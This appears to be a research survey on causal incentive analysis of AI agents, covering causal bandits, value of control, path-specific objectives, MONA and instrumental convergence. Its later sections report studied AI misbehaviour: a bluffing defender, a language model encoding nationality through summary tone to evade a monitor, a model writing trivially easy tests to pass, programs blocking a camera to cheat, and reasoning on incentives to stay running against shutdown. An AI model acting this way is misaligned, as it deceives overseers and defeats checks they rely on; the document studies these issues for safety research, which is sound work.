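Controlling an additional variable can do harm if the decision-maker can only force variables to constants. *Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) studies an agent with this limitation. The agent knows the causal graph but not the functions or probabilities, and some of the variables have hidden common causes. In each round it sets some variables to values it chooses, or leaves them all alone, and then receives a reward Y. It must find the best option by trial and error. With n two-valued variables it has 3^n options, because it can set each variable to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone.

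Many of these options are redundant. An intervention set is minimal if no proper subset, forced to the same values, gives the same average reward in every model with that graph. Every variable in a minimal set must have a directed path to the reward that avoids the other variables in the set. In the chain Z → X → Y, where Y is the reward, the set {X, Z} is not minimal because Z makes no difference once X is forced. The minimal sets are {X}, {Z} and the empty set, which means no intervention.

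A minimal set is possibly optimal if, in at least one model with the graph, the best way of forcing it beats the best way of forcing any other minimal set. Lee and Bareinboim work through an abstract example that could describe a heating system. A sensor Z controls a heater X, which affects a resident's comfort Y. The weather is a hidden cause of both Z and Y. Days are equally likely to be warm or cold, and the sensor turns the heater on only when it is cold. The resident is comfortable (Y = 1) if the heater is on in cold weather or off in warm weather.

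Y is always 1 when the system is left alone. Forcing the heater on gives an average of 0.5, because the resident is then too hot on warm days, and forcing it off also gives 0.5. But suppose the resident wants as much heat as possible, and Y is 1 for the heater plus 1 for warm weather. Leaving the system alone still gives 1, while forcing the heater on gives an average of 1.5. So the best choice can be either to leave everything alone or to force the heater (X). Forcing the sensor is never better than forcing the heater, because the sensor affects comfort only by changing how often the heater is on, and an average over the heater's two states cannot exceed the better one.

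The answer depends on where the hidden causes are.

| Hidden common causes in Z → X → Y | Possibly optimal choices |
|---|---|
| none | force X |
| of Z and Y | force X, or leave everything alone |
| of X and Y | force X, or force Z |
| of both pairs | force X, force Z, or leave everything alone |

Lee and Bareinboim prove that an agent can find these choices from the graph alone. To test a set of variables, it proceeds as follows:

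1. Delete every arrow into the set, including arrows from hidden causes, and ignore variables that no longer have a directed path to the reward.
2. Start a "territory" that contains only the reward. Add any variable that shares a hidden cause with a member, then add the descendants of the new members, and repeat until nothing changes.
3. Find the border, which consists of the parents of the territory that lie outside it. The set is possibly optimal if and only if it is identical to the border.

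In the heating example, testing the empty set deletes nothing. Comfort shares a hidden cause with the sensor, so the territory grows to include the sensor and then its descendant, the heater. No parents remain outside the territory, so the border is empty and the empty set passes. Testing {X} cuts the heater off from the sensor. The territory then contains only comfort and its border is {X}, so {X} passes. Testing {Z} cuts the sensor off from the weather, so the territory again contains only comfort. Its border is {X} instead of {Z}, so {Z} fails.

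Lee and Bareinboim tested the method in three simulated problems, repeating each simulation 300 times. They compared an agent that tried only the possibly optimal sets with agents that tried all minimal sets, all sets, or only options that forced every variable at once. The table gives each agent's regret, the total reward it lost compared with always choosing the best option. The number of available options is in brackets.

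| Problem | Possibly optimal sets | Minimal sets | All sets | All variables at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four variables, no hidden common causes, 1,000 rounds | 3.0 (4) | 48.0 (49) | 72 (81) | 12 (16) |
| Z → X → Y, hidden cause of X and Y, 1,000 rounds | 16.1 (4) | 21.4 (5) | 42.9 (9) | 272.1 (4) |
| Five variables, two hidden common causes, 10,000 rounds | 91.4 (16) | 472.4 (75) | 1,469.0 (243) | 2,784.8 (32) |

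In the last two problems, the agent that forced everything never chose the best option, because that option was not on its list. With the parameters that Lee and Bareinboim give in a technical report for the second problem, setting Z to 0 and leaving X alone earns about 0.77 per round, while forcing both earns at most 0.51, so the agent could not catch up however long it practiced. The agent that tried all sets could find the best option but spent more rounds on bad ones. In the third problem, it had about 16 times as many bad options as the agent with the short list, and about 16 times the regret.

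The list of possibly optimal sets changes if the agent cannot force some variables. Lee and Bareinboim (2018) study this case in *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-manipulable Variables*. Sets that contain those variables must be removed, and other sets may have to be added. In the chain without hidden causes, {X} is the only possibly optimal set, but an agent that cannot force X may still gain by forcing Z.

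### Choosing what to control and what to observe

An agent that forces a variable to a constant makes no use of what it can see. *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (2025) points out that in most applications the agent can choose the variable's value based on what it observes. For instance, a recommender can choose content according to the user's age or occupation. Lee and Bareinboim (2020), in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies*, let the agent decide which variables to control and, for each of them, which others to observe first.

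Their main example shows that controlling and observing everything can be a mistake. The example is again abstract, but a hospital story fits its equations. There are two treatments and two equally common types of patient. One type recovers with either treatment. The other recovers only with the right one, and each treatment is right half the time. A nurse examines the patient and can tell which treatment is right. The chart also has a label giving the patient's type, which is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong label makes the nurse choose the other treatment. A manager, who knows the patient's type but not the result of the examination, can take over the labels, the choice of treatment, or both.

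| What the manager controls | Proportion of patients who recover |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.9 |
| labels | 1.0 |
| treatments | 0.75 |
| labels and treatments | 0.75 |

When the manager chooses the treatments herself, she discards what the nurse learned from the examination and does worse than if she had done nothing. Correcting the labels instead lets the nurse always choose well.

The wizard in the definition of value of control would not have this problem. The hidden fact about which treatment is right needs its own node, with an arrow to the nurse's choice, because background variables are independent. The wizard could use that node to choose the right treatment every time, so the value of control of the treatment is 0.1. The manager can use only what she observes, so she would lose 0.15 by taking over the same variable. A positive value of control is therefore a poor reason to give a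 real agent control, unless the agent can observe what the existing mechanism responds to.

This graph allows 15 combinations of what to control and what to observe. Lee and Bareinboim show that only two of them have no redundant parts and could be optimal: controlling the labels given the patient's type, and controlling the treatments given the patient's type. For graphs in general, their conditions for discarding a combination are sufficient but not necessary, so an agent that uses them may still waste time on combinations that are never best.

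### One agent, two decisions

The manager's choices of label and treatment are two decisions by the same agent. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply the single-decision theory to such cases. An analyst can treat the agent's whole policy as one decision, or study one decision while holding the rules for the others fixed.

Treating the whole policy as one decision lets the agent coordinate its choices, but the analyst can no longer tell which decision an incentive belongs to. The graph also becomes less informative about value of control. Suppose an analyst models Mr Jones as choosing a watering policy that a machine applies each morning. The sprinkler becomes a chance node with arrows from the policy, the forecast and the newspaper. The analyst cannot delete the newspaper's arrow, because it no longer leads into a decision, so there is a directed path from the newspaper through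 the sprinkler to the grass. The test therefore fails to rule out value of control for the newspaper, although Mr Jones can still choose a policy that ignores it.

Holding the other decisions fixed keeps the incentives separate, but the result depends on the rules the analyst assumes for those decisions. Carey illustrates this with a combination lock that opens at 9-9. One decision sets the first dial and another sets the second, and utility is 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. If the first dial is at 9, the best second digit is 9, and changing the second dial to any other digit would reduce utility from 1 to 0. The second decision therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the second dial. If the first dial is at 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second dial shows, so the incentive disappears.

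At 8-8, neither decision has an incentive on its dial, because changing one digit alone cannot open the lock. An analyst who holds each decision fixed in turn might conclude that the agent has no use for the dials. If she treats the policy as one decision, she will find that 9-9 is the only optimal choice and that there is an incentive on both dials.

Carey proposes four definitions, which require the incentive to be present under every policy for the other decisions, every optimal policy, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy of any kind. His lock has the incentive under every definition except the strictest, since the first decision might choose 8. Three variations on the lock, invented for this report, show how the other three definitions differ.

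| Lock | Any policy | Every optimal policy | At least one optimal policy | At least one policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each dial opens its own box at 9, worth 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Carey's lock | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The lock also opens whenever the first dial is at 0 | no | no | yes | yes |
| As above, but opening it with 9-9 is worth only 0.5 | no | no | no | yes |

In the third row, setting the first dial to 0 and setting it to 9 are both optimal, but the agent needs the second dial only if it sets the first to 9. In the last row, every optimal policy sets the first dial to 0, so the incentive exists only for an agent that follows a suboptimal policy. Carey suggests using optimal policies to study a fully trained system and including the others when suboptimal behaviour also matters. If an incentive exists under one definition in the table, it also exists under every definition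 to its right.

The single-decision test can rule out all four incentives. Carey turns the other decisions into chance nodes and applies the usual directed-path test to the remaining one. Any rule for another decision is one of the functions a chance node could have, so no rule can create an incentive that the test excludes. For example, the second decision cannot have an incentive on the first dial, because no directed path leads from that decision to the dial.

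But the test is not complete for the stricter definitions. Suppose a person writes herself a note, reads it later and then acts, and only the action affects her utility. The graph is the chain first decision → note → second decision → utility. She can always ignore the note and take the best action, and this policy is optimal in every model with that graph, so no model has an incentive on the note under every optimal policy. Yet the note passes the test, because it lies on a directed path to utility when the second decision becomes a chance node.

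If the condition only has to hold under at least one optimal policy, the test cannot be improved. Suppose action 1 is best. The person could write "1" on the note and then do what the note says. This policy is also optimal, and under it, changing the note would change her action. The copying model from the single-decision proof works for any graph, because a later decision on the path can copy the node before it.

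### What a later decision needs to know

When an agent makes several decisions, the best choice at one can depend on the policy it followed at earlier ones. Suppose a woman puts her keys on one of two shelves in the morning and looks on one shelf in the evening, with a utility of 1 if she finds them. The best place to look depends on her morning policy if she has forgotten where she put the keys, but not if she remembers.

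A graph with the second property is soluble, or has sufficient recall. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, give the formal condition. Add a node Π_i with an arrow to each decision D_i, to represent the rule that the decision follows. The graph is soluble if the decisions can be put in an order such that, for every i,

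Π_{<i} ⊥ U(D_i) | Fa(D_i).

Here Π_{<i} is the set of rules for earlier decisions, U(D_i) is the set of utility nodes downstream of D_i, and Fa(D_i) contains D_i and its observations. The condition means that someone who knows the decision and what the agent observed learns nothing more about the relevant utility from the earlier rules. An agent that remembers all its earlier decisions and observations always meets it, but some agents with worse memories do too.

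To test an observation in a soluble graph, the analyst deletes the arrow from one useless observation, rechecks the remaining observations, and repeats this until no useless ones remain. Removing one arrow can make another useless, but the final graph does not depend on the order of deletion. Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen proved in 2000 that this procedure is sound. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that it is complete for observations of chance nodes, which means that if an arrow from a chance node remains, observing that node has positive value in at least one model with the graph.

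This is hard to prove because a later decision may make up for information that an earlier one lacked. A quiz illustrates how van Merwijk and colleagues' construction avoids this problem. Each of two sealed envelopes contains a plus or a minus sign, and the quizmaster picks one envelope at random as the target. The contestant first opens one envelope, then names an envelope and says which sign it contains. She gets a point for naming the target and a point for giving the correct sign.

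If the only point were for naming the target, she would not need to know the target until she answered. With both points available, it helps to know the target before opening an envelope, because she can then open it and always score 2. Otherwise she opens the wrong envelope half the time and then has to guess the target's sign, so she averages 1.75. With the extra point, her second decision cannot make up for a wrong first one. The general proof repeats this trick for as many later decisions as necessary.

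The theorem excludes observations of the agent's own earlier decisions, because the procedure is not complete for them. The procedure doesn't delete the arrow from the morning shelf to the evening search, since the shelf affects whether she finds the keys. But if she always puts the keys on the left shelf, she doesn't need to remember anything. Observing the earlier decision therefore has zero value in every model with this graph.

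Nilsson and Lauritzen's result also gives a sound test for value of control in soluble graphs. After the deletions, the agent can still reach its highest expected utility in every model with the original graph. If a variable then has no directed path to utility, controlling it has no value, by the same argument as for a single decision. Completeness is harder to establish. Van Merwijk and colleagues' theorem covers only value of information, and Carey's 2024 thesis proves soundness but not completeness for the tests for instrumental control, response and impact incentives with several decisions. Everitt and colleagues list graphical criteria for several decisions as a topic for further research.

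### When other policies adapt

Holding other agents' policies fixed can also mislead an analyst. Suppose a casino offers a gambler 2 for calling a fair coin correctly and charges him 1 for a wrong call. He averages 0.5. If he could see the coin, he would always win 2, so with the casino's behaviour fixed, seeing the coin is worth 1.5. But a casino that knew he could see it would withdraw the bet, and his average would fall from 0.5 to 0. Everitt and colleagues give the same warning about calculations of control, which also compare the actual situation with a changed one that other agents may adapt to.

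*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes interventions made before agents choose their policies from interventions made afterwards. In its example, a mouse on ice tries to go left or right and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so a mouse that tries to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenter reduces the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1 before the mouse chooses its policy, and the mouse can learn this, it will try to go left and still get the cheese with probability 0.7. If the change comes after the mouse has chosen its policy, it will keep trying to go right and get the cheese with probability 0.3.

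Kenton and colleagues represent this by adding a mechanism node for each variable, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. An arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule means the mouse adapts to where the cheese usually is. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policies if their actions influenced the world differently.

Adaptation explains a puzzling result about actor-critic learning, which trains an actor and a critic together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic scores them by predicting the reward that will follow. The action affects the state of the environment, which affects the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and the critic's utility depends on how accurate its predictions are.

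Suppose the actor controls a cleaning robot that can mop or wait. Mopping leaves the floor clean and earns a reward of 1, while waiting leaves it dirty and earns 0. A well-trained critic gives these actions scores of 1 and 0, so the actor mops. The critic would still give mopping a score of 1 if the robot mopped but the floor stayed as dirty as it would be after waiting. As with the Q-learner's estimate, no directed path leads from the state to the score, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the floor.

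Suppose the engineers change the environment before training, so that a second robot cleans the floor only when the first waits, and mopping with a dirty mop makes the floor dirtier. The critic learns to score waiting at 1 and mopping at 0, and the actor waits. In both environments the actor chooses whichever action leaves the floor clean. It behaves as if it had the incentive that the single-decision test rules out, because the critic has learned how the floor affects reward.

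*Discovering Agents* restricts the single-decision test to cases where no other mechanism adapts to the intervention that the analyst is considering. A recommender meets this condition if no other mechanism in the system adapts when posts start to affect opinions differently. The actor does not, because the critic adapts when actions start to affect the floor differently. Other variables, such as users' opinions, may change as long as the functions that govern them do not.

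A full theory of several agents could change the test results in either direction. Carey notes that if a rival is known to choose its policy well, this limits what it can do and may rule out some incentives that the single-agent test allows. But if the rival can observe and respond to an agent's policy, that policy may influence the rival by a route that the original graph does not show. The critic provides a similar route from the environment to the actor, although it is not a rival.

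One solution is to treat the actor and critic as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues suggested this, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proves that it works for a one-step actor-critic system. It shows that a simpler model without the critic correctly represents the behaviour of the detailed one, and that the remaining agent's utility is the reward. In the simpler graph, the state passes the single-decision test, as it does when an analyst treats a whole Q-learner as the agent.

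Whether to use the simpler graph depends on whether the critic can still learn. If the engineers freeze the critic's scores and then change how mopping affects the floor, the actor will keep mopping and leave the floor dirty. The critic no longer adapts, so the condition holds, and the test correctly rules out an incentive on the floor. Kenton and colleagues similarly distinguish a trained policy, which usually cannot adapt once training stops, from the whole training process, which would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

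## Objectives that remove a control incentive

If control incentives help explain what trained systems do, removing one should change a system's behaviour. Designers usually can't stop posts from affecting opinions, or opinions from affecting clicks, but they can choose what the recommender maximises. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a general way to choose an objective that gives an agent no control incentive on a particular variable.

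The method is meant for "delicate" variables, such as a person's political views. An agent could easily do harm by deliberately influencing a delicate variable, yet it is hard to write a reward that specifies what the variable should be. Sometimes nobody should make that choice. For example, it may be unethical for a company to rank its users' political views. In other cases the reward would not work. If the variable is the device that calculates the agent's reward, a penalty for tampering is useless once the agent has tampered with the device.

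### Scoring a post without its influence on opinions

For the recommender, the method has four steps:

1. Choose the variable to protect, which here is the user's opinion O.
2. Choose a reference decision, such as the neutral post.
3. Score each post d by the clicks it would get if the user saw d but had the opinion that the reference post would have produced.
4. Train the recommender to maximise this score.

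In symbols, the score of a post d is E[U_{d, O_neutral}]. This is the kind of nested counterfactual that defines the control incentive, now used as an objective. The neutral post scores 5.3 and the polarising post scores 4.3, so the recommender shows the neutral one. The designers give up 1.1 clicks per user, because the polarising post would really have got 6.4. (Farquhar and colleagues subtract the score of the reference decision, which gives 0 and −1.0 and leaves the ranking unchanged.)

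The graph for the new objective has no arrow from the post to the opinion, so the opinion fails the directed-path test. Polarised users still click more in the real world, but the test applies to the objective the system was trained on. Farquhar and colleagues also say the trained agent does not intend to influence the protected variable, which fits Ward and colleagues' proof that intention requires the same path.

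A bad reference can lead the recommender to polarise its users, even though its objective gives it no credit for doing so. Suppose polarised users make their 3 extra clicks only on polarising posts, so a neutral post always gets 5. The polarising post scores 4.3 if the neutral post is the reference, so the recommender chooses the neutral post. But with the polarising post as the reference, its score rises to 6.4 and the recommender chooses it instead.

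When there are several steps, the designers must also remove indirect routes. Good recommendations make users more loyal, and loyal users see more posts, which may change their views. The objective must therefore hold users' views to their reference course at every later step, however their loyalty changes.

### Where the reference course comes from

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the protected variable would have developed. The most principled is to simulate a policy that the designers trust, but this requires a good simulation of the whole system. If the designers know how the variable tends to change by itself, they can model that change with a rule instead. The simplest is to freeze the variable at its initial value, which works if it changes little. The estimate must not depend on the agent's current decision, because this would restore the path.

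Several earlier proposals are special cases of this method. One is the redesigned recommender that Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2021, which amounts to freezing the user's preferences. Its reward comes from clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, instead of from real clicks. No arrow runs from the influenced opinions to the predicted clicks, so the recommender has no control incentive on those opinions. It still has a control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it looks for posts that the user would like.

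For this to work, the model must predict what the user would click if earlier posts had not changed their opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user were offered that post alone.

This removes the influence of earlier posts, but not a post's influence on its own clicks. In the small recommender, the polarising post changes the user's opinion before the user decides how much to click. A model trained on single posts would predict 6.4 clicks for the polarising post and 5.3 for the neutral one, and the recommender would go back to polarising people. If nobody is polarised at the start, the model should predict 4 and 5 clicks instead. As with the critic that scored the cleaning robot, the graph has no path from the current user's opinion to the predicted score, but the predictor has learned how opinions affect clicks.

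### Two games with known answers

The 2022 paper first tests path-specific objectives in a game simple enough to solve by hand. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to get the higher reward.

The designers remove the agent's incentive to move the person by scoring every action as if the person were still on the path. The short path then appears to earn nothing even after the agent barges through, so the agent takes the long one. Farquhar and colleagues score both agents with a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for barging. The ordinary agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1, although the path-specific agent's own objective includes no penalty for barging.

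*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses the method against deception. In the paper's first game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It can defend or retreat, and an opponent attacks only if it retreats. The defender gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. Always defending averages 2.9, while the honest policy of retreating when weak averages 2.8, so the defender does best by bluffing. With the arrow from its decision to the opponent's removed, only the 1 for suiting its type depends on its choice, and it learns the honest policy.

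In the second game, the agent knows a number and sends a signal to a partner who bets on it. The agent can gain utility only by influencing the partner, so without that path every policy looks equally good and the agent learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues had more success with a monitor that checks each new policy for deception before the agent can adopt it. With the monitor, the agent learned the best honest policy in both games. However, the monitor needs a safe policy to start from and checks every possible case, which would be hard in a larger problem.

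### Learners that shift their own data

These games show what an optimal agent would do. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already found that real learning programs can behave differently. They studied programs that can improve their results by changing the data they will receive later. They say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise.

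In one test, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is as follows.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the program's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The program is trained to maximise only its current reward, so the next round's state is not on any path to its objective, and the program should defect. Programs trained by a simple gradient method almost always defected.

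Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The programs now often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each program's own training still did not account for the future, but the selection process favoured programs that had benefited from their earlier cooperation. In a separate prediction test, programs also learned to make one prediction worse because this made another quantity easier to predict later.

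An analyst whose graph showed only the inner objective would wrongly conclude that the system had no incentive to influence its future data. The graph has to show everything that shapes the final program, including the rule for choosing which programs to keep.

A third result does not fit even this larger graph. Krueger and colleagues trained a Q-learner on the current reward alone, without any selection, and in three runs out of five it cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It probably misestimated the rewards. Because the learner tends to repeat its moves, cooperation mostly earns 0 and defection mostly earns −0.5 in its experience, and it wrongly attributes the effect of the previous move to the current one. Defecting would always have earned 0.5 more in the current round. A learner that has not found an optimal policy may therefore behave as if it had a control incentive even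 when it has none.

The remedy, context swapping, moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every step, so another program receives the benefits of its cooperation. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in the simple tests, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some small populations with frequent selection.

### The simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users a topic makes them more interested in it, and users who like their recommendations return more often. Recommenders became accurate sooner with population-based training than with ordinary training, and their users' interests changed faster and by a larger amount. At equal accuracy, population-based training changed interests more only when accuracy exceeded 60 per cent, which suggests that weaker recommenders could not exploit their influence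 on users. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation.

Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulation to test path-specific objectives, with ten types of user, ten types of article and 100 random seeds. They protected users' interests but not their loyalty, because they considered it acceptable to win loyalty through good service. The recommenders learned as before, but the score used to choose which of them to copy was now calculated as if users' interests had followed the reference course.

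All three ways of estimating that course reduced the change in interests without meaningfully harming accuracy, but loyalty changed about as fast as before. Simulating a reference policy, in this case random recommendations, worked slightly better than the two simpler methods. None of the three increased training time by more than 15 per cent. Context swapping seemed to work at first, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate and led to larger changes in interests.

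The experiment supports the concept, since removing the incentive reduced the behaviour it was supposed to explain. But users' interests still changed. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics.

### Tests on language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply the control-incentive definition and its graphical test to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action using all later rewards, so every later state and reward can have a control incentive. Their method, MONA, uses only the action's immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base this opinion on what actually happens next. Later states and rewards then fail the directed-path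 test, but the overseer's approval still passes, so the system may have reason to mislead the overseer. The paper describes the 2021 recommender as a special case of MONA.

The experiments compare MONA with ordinary training, using the same rewards. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code and is rewarded when the code passes those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Its code scored high on these tests but did badly on separate, more thorough ones. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code.

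In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then made a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

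Farquhar and colleagues then restored the path. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and based the reward on the resulting decision, instead of asking an overseer whether the summary looked useful. The hidden use of nationality returned, even though the training was still short-sighted. Because the behaviour disappeared without the path and returned with it, this is better evidence than removal alone, but it still comes from tasks with only two steps.

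A third experiment used a small grid where a program should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original project's released data that programs cheated 91.5 per cent of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA training. Heath's own runs used learned overseers instead of the perfect one. None of the resulting programs cheated much, but the best did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent in the original. They may have learned too little to cheat, because they trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original.

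More recent models show a similar pattern without retraining. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models office and computing tasks that each had an official procedure and a shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 17 of 210 trials when it was permitted and useful, and in 1 when it was permitted but useless for the task. The researchers do not use the formal definition of a control incentive, and they point out that behaviour alone does not reveal a model's motives. Still, the comparison changes only whether the shortcut helps, so it is a behavioural counterpart of cutting the path from a variable to utility.

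MONA does not guarantee that a model will avoid such behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model could pursue a long plan for reasons that did not come from this training, such as a character its developers had given it. A model trained with MONA may also never discover good strategies that its overseer can't foresee. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder.

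### Indifference instead of protection

An agent without a control incentive on a variable has no reason either to change it or to keep it as it is. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this indifference, because a recommender whose objective rewarded stable opinions might prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

The ice-cream game shows a drawback of indifference. When Farquhar and colleagues made their path-specific agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. It then took the short path, which was now clear, and this raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. With the penalty for pushing included, its average fell to 0.9. The agent would not push anybody in deliberately, but it would take advantage of an accident, and its objective gave it no reason to help the person out.

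It can also do harm as a side effect. Suppose the polarising post is more attractive than before and gets 6 clicks by itself. If opinions are held to the course they would take under the neutral post, the polarising post scores 6.3 and the neutral post 5.3, so the recommender shows the polarising post and still polarises users. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only for stable variables, meaning those that are unlikely to be harmed by behaviour not aimed at changing them. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influence from many directions, but they know of no general way to prove stability, and their own simulated users were not stable.

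Freezing a person's preferences can even keep them from recovering. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. In his natural state, he values each showing at −100, but once he believes in the theories, he values each showing at 100. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. If he already believes in them when the designers record his preferences, a system that maximises those preferences will show him conspiracy theories forever, and he will never recover.

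Carroll and colleagues treat this as an incentive to influence Bob. Under the definition of a control incentive, the influence is a side effect, because his later beliefs do not affect the system's score. Either way, the outcome is bad for him. If the designers instead used the beliefs he would have if left alone as the reference, every conspiracy theory after the first would score −100, and the system would stop.

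To use this reference, designers need to know how Bob would have changed. They may be able to estimate this from ordinary experiments for a single step, but generally not for several steps, because a variable such as loyalty would have to take two values at once, like the mood of the user whom the app greeted. Designers can calculate both values by rerunning the same user with the same background values in a simulation, but the result is only as accurate as the simulation.

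These objectives also have to cover every variable that needs protection. If posts also influence clicks through the user's mood, an objective that protects only opinions still lets the recommender make users angry.

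## Instrumental convergence in terms of control incentives

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with many different final goals would pursue the same instrumental goals. Stephen Omohundro argued for a version of it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom did in 2012. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and a machine that fetches coffee both have a reason to stay on, because neither can do its job when switched off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists self-preservation, self-improvement, acquiring resources and keeping the same goals as common examples. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) adds "technological perfection" and preventing counterfeit utility, which is apparent success that does not achieve the goal.

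If instrumental convergence holds, people can predict some of what an agent will do without knowing its final goals. But they need to know exactly what the claim means, and Carey writes in his thesis that the notion of a convergent instrumental goal "has not been formally defined". He hopes incentive concepts will clarify it. He writes that the instrumental control incentive will "correspond to" convergent instrumental goals, and gives an AI system's hypothetical drives to survive and to acquire computing power as examples of undesirable control incentives.

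Ward and colleagues make the weaker claim that the incentive formalises instrumental goals, without calling them "convergent". This is more accurate because a structural causal influence model includes a function for every utility node, so an agent that wants something else needs a different model. The incentive therefore describes the instrumental goals of one agent with one utility function, and establishing convergence would require comparing many utility functions.

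The directed-path test covers every utility function that fits the graph, but a variable can pass it while being an instrumental goal under only one of them. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the variable is an instrumental goal under many utility functions, as instrumental convergence requires.

Expressing the instrumental convergence thesis in terms of control incentives requires two additions. The first is a family of utility functions, with some measure of how common each kind is. The second is a direction, because a control incentive applies to a whole variable and "staying on" is only one value of a variable.

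### Nine destinations and an off switch

A small example shows why both additions are necessary. Suppose an agent makes a single decision in which it names one of nine destinations and chooses whether to keep running or shut down. It reaches the destination it named if it keeps running, and otherwise ends up in a tenth outcome, whatever destination it named. Let the variable R indicate whether the agent is running. The decision affects utility both through R and directly, through the choice of destination.

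We can represent ignorance about what the agent wants by drawing the utilities of the ten outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so running is best with probability 0.9 and shutting down with probability 0.1. Running is therefore optimal under most utility functions, although the best destination differs between them.

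Now consider the control incentive on R in two possible draws.

| | Best destination | Shutdown | Best decision | Utility | Utility if R had its other value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draw | 0.8 | 0.4 | keep running | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Second draw | 0.8 | 0.95 | shut down | 0.95 | at most 0.8 |

The agent has a control incentive on R in both draws. In the second draw, the last column depends on which destination the agent named before shutting down, but no destination is worth 0.95. The incentive disappears only if shutdown is exactly as good as the best destination, which has probability zero. An agent that wants to be off therefore has a control incentive on R just as surely as one that wants to be on.

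Counting how many utility functions produce a control incentive does not identify convergent instrumental goals. Suppose the agent can also paint itself red or blue, and each colour adds its own randomly drawn amount to utility. Almost every draw produces a control incentive on the colour, but red is the better colour in only half of them, so being red would not count as a convergent instrumental goal.

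A better definition would combine the incentive with both additions. X = x could count as a convergent instrumental goal for a family of utility functions if, under most of them, every optimal policy brings about X = x, and utility would fall if X instead took the value it would have had under some other decision. Running meets this condition in 90 per cent of draws, and being red meets it in 50 per cent. The requirement that utility would fall also excludes drawbacks, such as the polarised opinions that reduce a recommender's clicks.

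### Power as attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, supply a family and a direction in a different framework. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. For a reward function R, let V\*_R(s, γ) be the highest total discounted reward that the agent can get when it starts in state s. Turner and colleagues define the power of the state as an average over reward functions:

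POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E_R[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

The definition of power subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can no longer affect that reward. The factor in front turns the total into a weighted average per step, which keeps power finite as γ approaches 1.

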